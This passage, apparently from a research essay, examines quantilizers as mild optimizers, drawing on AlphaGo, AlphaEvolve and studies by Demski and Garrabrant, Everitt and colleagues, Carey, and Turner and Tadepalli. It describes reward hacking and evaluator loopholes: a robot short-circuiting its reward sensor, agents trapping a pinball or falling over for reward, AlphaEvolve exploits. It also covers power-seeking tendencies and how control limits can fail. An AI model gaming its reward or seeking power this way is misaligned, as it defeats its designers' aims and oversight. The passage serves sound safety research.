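It is also unclear whether to trust a base policy that has been improved by search. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. Someone who trusts strong human Go players has no automatic reason to trust a network after millions of games of self-play. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds relative to the newest policy, but it offers little protection if repeated rounds of selection have already made that policy thousands of times as harmful as the original.

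How serious this is depends on what improved the policy. The rules of Go decided who won AlphaGo Zero's training games, so if the goal is to win at Go, training had no mistaken final score to exploit. If a flawed evaluator had chosen the training examples, the new base policy would already contain behaviour that exploits the flaw, and a quantilizer would treat that behaviour as ordinary.

Hints from people don't have quite the same problem. The number that helped with Nikodym sets came from known mathematics, not from selecting programs that scored well, so it didn't amplify errors in AlphaEvolve's evaluator. The hint could still change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so the new distribution would need testing. Another possibility is a base distribution that imitates the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess. It would include some of AlphaZero's ideas without the moves those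 players didn't trust. This would be slow, and it is unclear how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn and pass on.

I think a better base distribution is the most promising way to extend a mild optimizer's reach, but only if people can separately establish that the new base is trustworthy. A base distribution produced by a long search still reflects the selection done in that search.

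### Whether small steps are enough

Someone could instead divide a difficult task into steps and use a moderate q for each. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result took 15 successive edits. If each edit had a 1 in 100 chance under the base policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make each one reliably. The same approach could work for a long proof made of fairly likely steps.

This works only if the evaluator can measure progress before the end, as it could for FunSearch's sets. Dividing the game into moves would not have made move 37 more likely, because that move was already a single step.

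Even when small steps work, 15 edits with q = 0.01 at each step can allow selection by a total factor of 10³⁰. This doesn't matter much if the only possible harm is wasted computing time at each step. But if the edits could combine into a program that harms its users, the limit on each step provides almost no protection. People could add protection by inspecting the whole program after each edit and refusing to continue if they didn't trust it, although this would depend on their ability to understand unfamiliar code.

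### Ordinary actions that contain a search

AlphaEvolve's results raise a further difficulty because its language model wrote programs that ran their own searches. Calling a standard optimizer is ordinary in programming, so a quantilizer with a language model as its base could easily choose a program that does this. The program's search would not be mild, even though the quantilizer's choice of program was.

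MIRI discusses the objection that an agent aiming only for a good enough result may build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get one. It answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution treats doing so as bizarre. But the base distribution doesn't treat code that solves optimization problems as bizarre. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

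The guarantee still holds mathematically, because the base's expected cost already includes any harm done by the optimizers it usually produces. But anyone estimating that cost would have to trace the programs' consequences instead of checking whether the code looked normal. A reasoning model raises the same problem if each draw is a full attempt, because it can search within its chain of reasoning.

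This makes it easier for a quantilizer to match AlphaEvolve and Astra, but harder to say that a system built on such a base is mild.

### Exact scores and flawed ones

The final score in almost all of these discoveries was exact because it came from a won game, a measured set or a checked proof. When people want exactly what the score measures and nothing else is at stake, a maximizer is the better choice because a quantilizer only makes the best result less likely. These cases are therefore good evidence of how much a mild optimizer might miss, but weak evidence of the harm it might prevent.

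Some evaluators in these systems made mistakes. For example, AlphaGo's evaluation stayed wrong for several moves after Lee's move 78 in game 4. We can't tell whether a quantilizer over human play would have replied better, because that depends on how often strong players would choose the correct reply and whether AlphaGo's mistaken evaluation would have ranked that reply too low to keep.

#### Luck and loopholes

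Demski and Garrabrant distinguish several ways in which selecting for an imperfect score can go wrong. In the simplest, which they call regressional, the score is the true quality plus random error, so the winners are partly lucky. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, about half of the winner's score advantage is luck. Best-of-n still helps, because the other half comes from higher quality. The noisy tests of question-answering programs mostly had this problem, which is why retesting helped.

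"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes an extremal case, in which the score tracks true quality among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. AlphaEvolve's loopholes are examples. Quantilization is meant for this kind of failure, but it protects people only if real successes are common enough compared with the loopholes.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out a version of this condition in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there.

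Suppose at most 0.1% of states have a corrupted reward, and at least 3.2% of states have a true reward above about 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, corrupted states make up about 3.2% of the states a quantilizer might pick. It then gets a true reward of at least 0.968 with a probability of at least 0.968, so its average reward is at least about 0.94, which is at most about 0.06 less than a perfect agent would get. Under the same conditions, agents that always pursued a particular observed reward could lose nearly all of the possible reward.

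When real discoveries are rare, programs that exploit loopholes can outnumber them. For example, 1 program in 1,000 might get the highest possible score by exploiting a loophole, while 1 in a million sets a real record with the next-highest score.

| q | Chance of a loophole | Chance of the real record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Making q smaller raises the chance of finding the record only until the selected fraction contains only loopholes. With an exact evaluator and no loopholes, a quantilizer with a q of 1 in a million would find the record every time. For discoveries this rare, fixing the evaluator helps more than adjusting q. Users of AlphaEvolve fixed their evaluators when they noticed exploits, but they could do so partly because they could inspect a winning function before relying on it.

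Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent picking at random among high-reward policies may keep ending up in the same corrupted state if many of those policies lead there. The same could happen with programs if hundreds of different ones exploit the same loophole. Their more general agent avoids this problem by choosing among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, but they call it impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

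#### Experiments with a wrong objective

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where the stated objective differed from the real one. In one, an agent controlled a simulated car between two hills and earned reward for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In another, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward rather than for hopping along. In the third, a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that scored best on the stated objective.

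| Task | Human demonstrations | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitating all demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Clearly better with q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real objective than the optimizer. But only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, and it didn't do so on pinball, the only task the guarantee covers. The small number of demonstrations may partly explain this, since 1% of 380 games is about four, which is very little to train a network on. The experiments are stronger evidence for quantilizing over maximizing a bad objective than for quantilizing over copying people.

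#### Power-seeking

A more general worry about flawed objectives is that agents with many different goals may all seek power, because having more options helps with most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency doesn't require perfect optimization. In one example, Pac-Man can either die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. If a goal makes the agent choose death, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit gives a goal that makes it choose survival. At least twice as many goals therefore lead to survival as to death. The argument applies to any decision procedure that people can redirect this way, whether or not it maximizes anything.

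Whether a quantilizer meets this condition depends on its base. If the base gives the three outcomes equal probability, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 is a maximizer and has the same tendency. Suppose instead that the base gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer can choose the fruits at most 4% of the time whatever its goal, so changing the goal cannot redirect it towards survival.

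Here the cap limits the tendency because the base already makes those outcomes rare. If actions that give an agent power over people have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes them at most 1% of the time. The same limit keeps it from playing move 37 more often, since the cap applies equally to both kinds of rare action.
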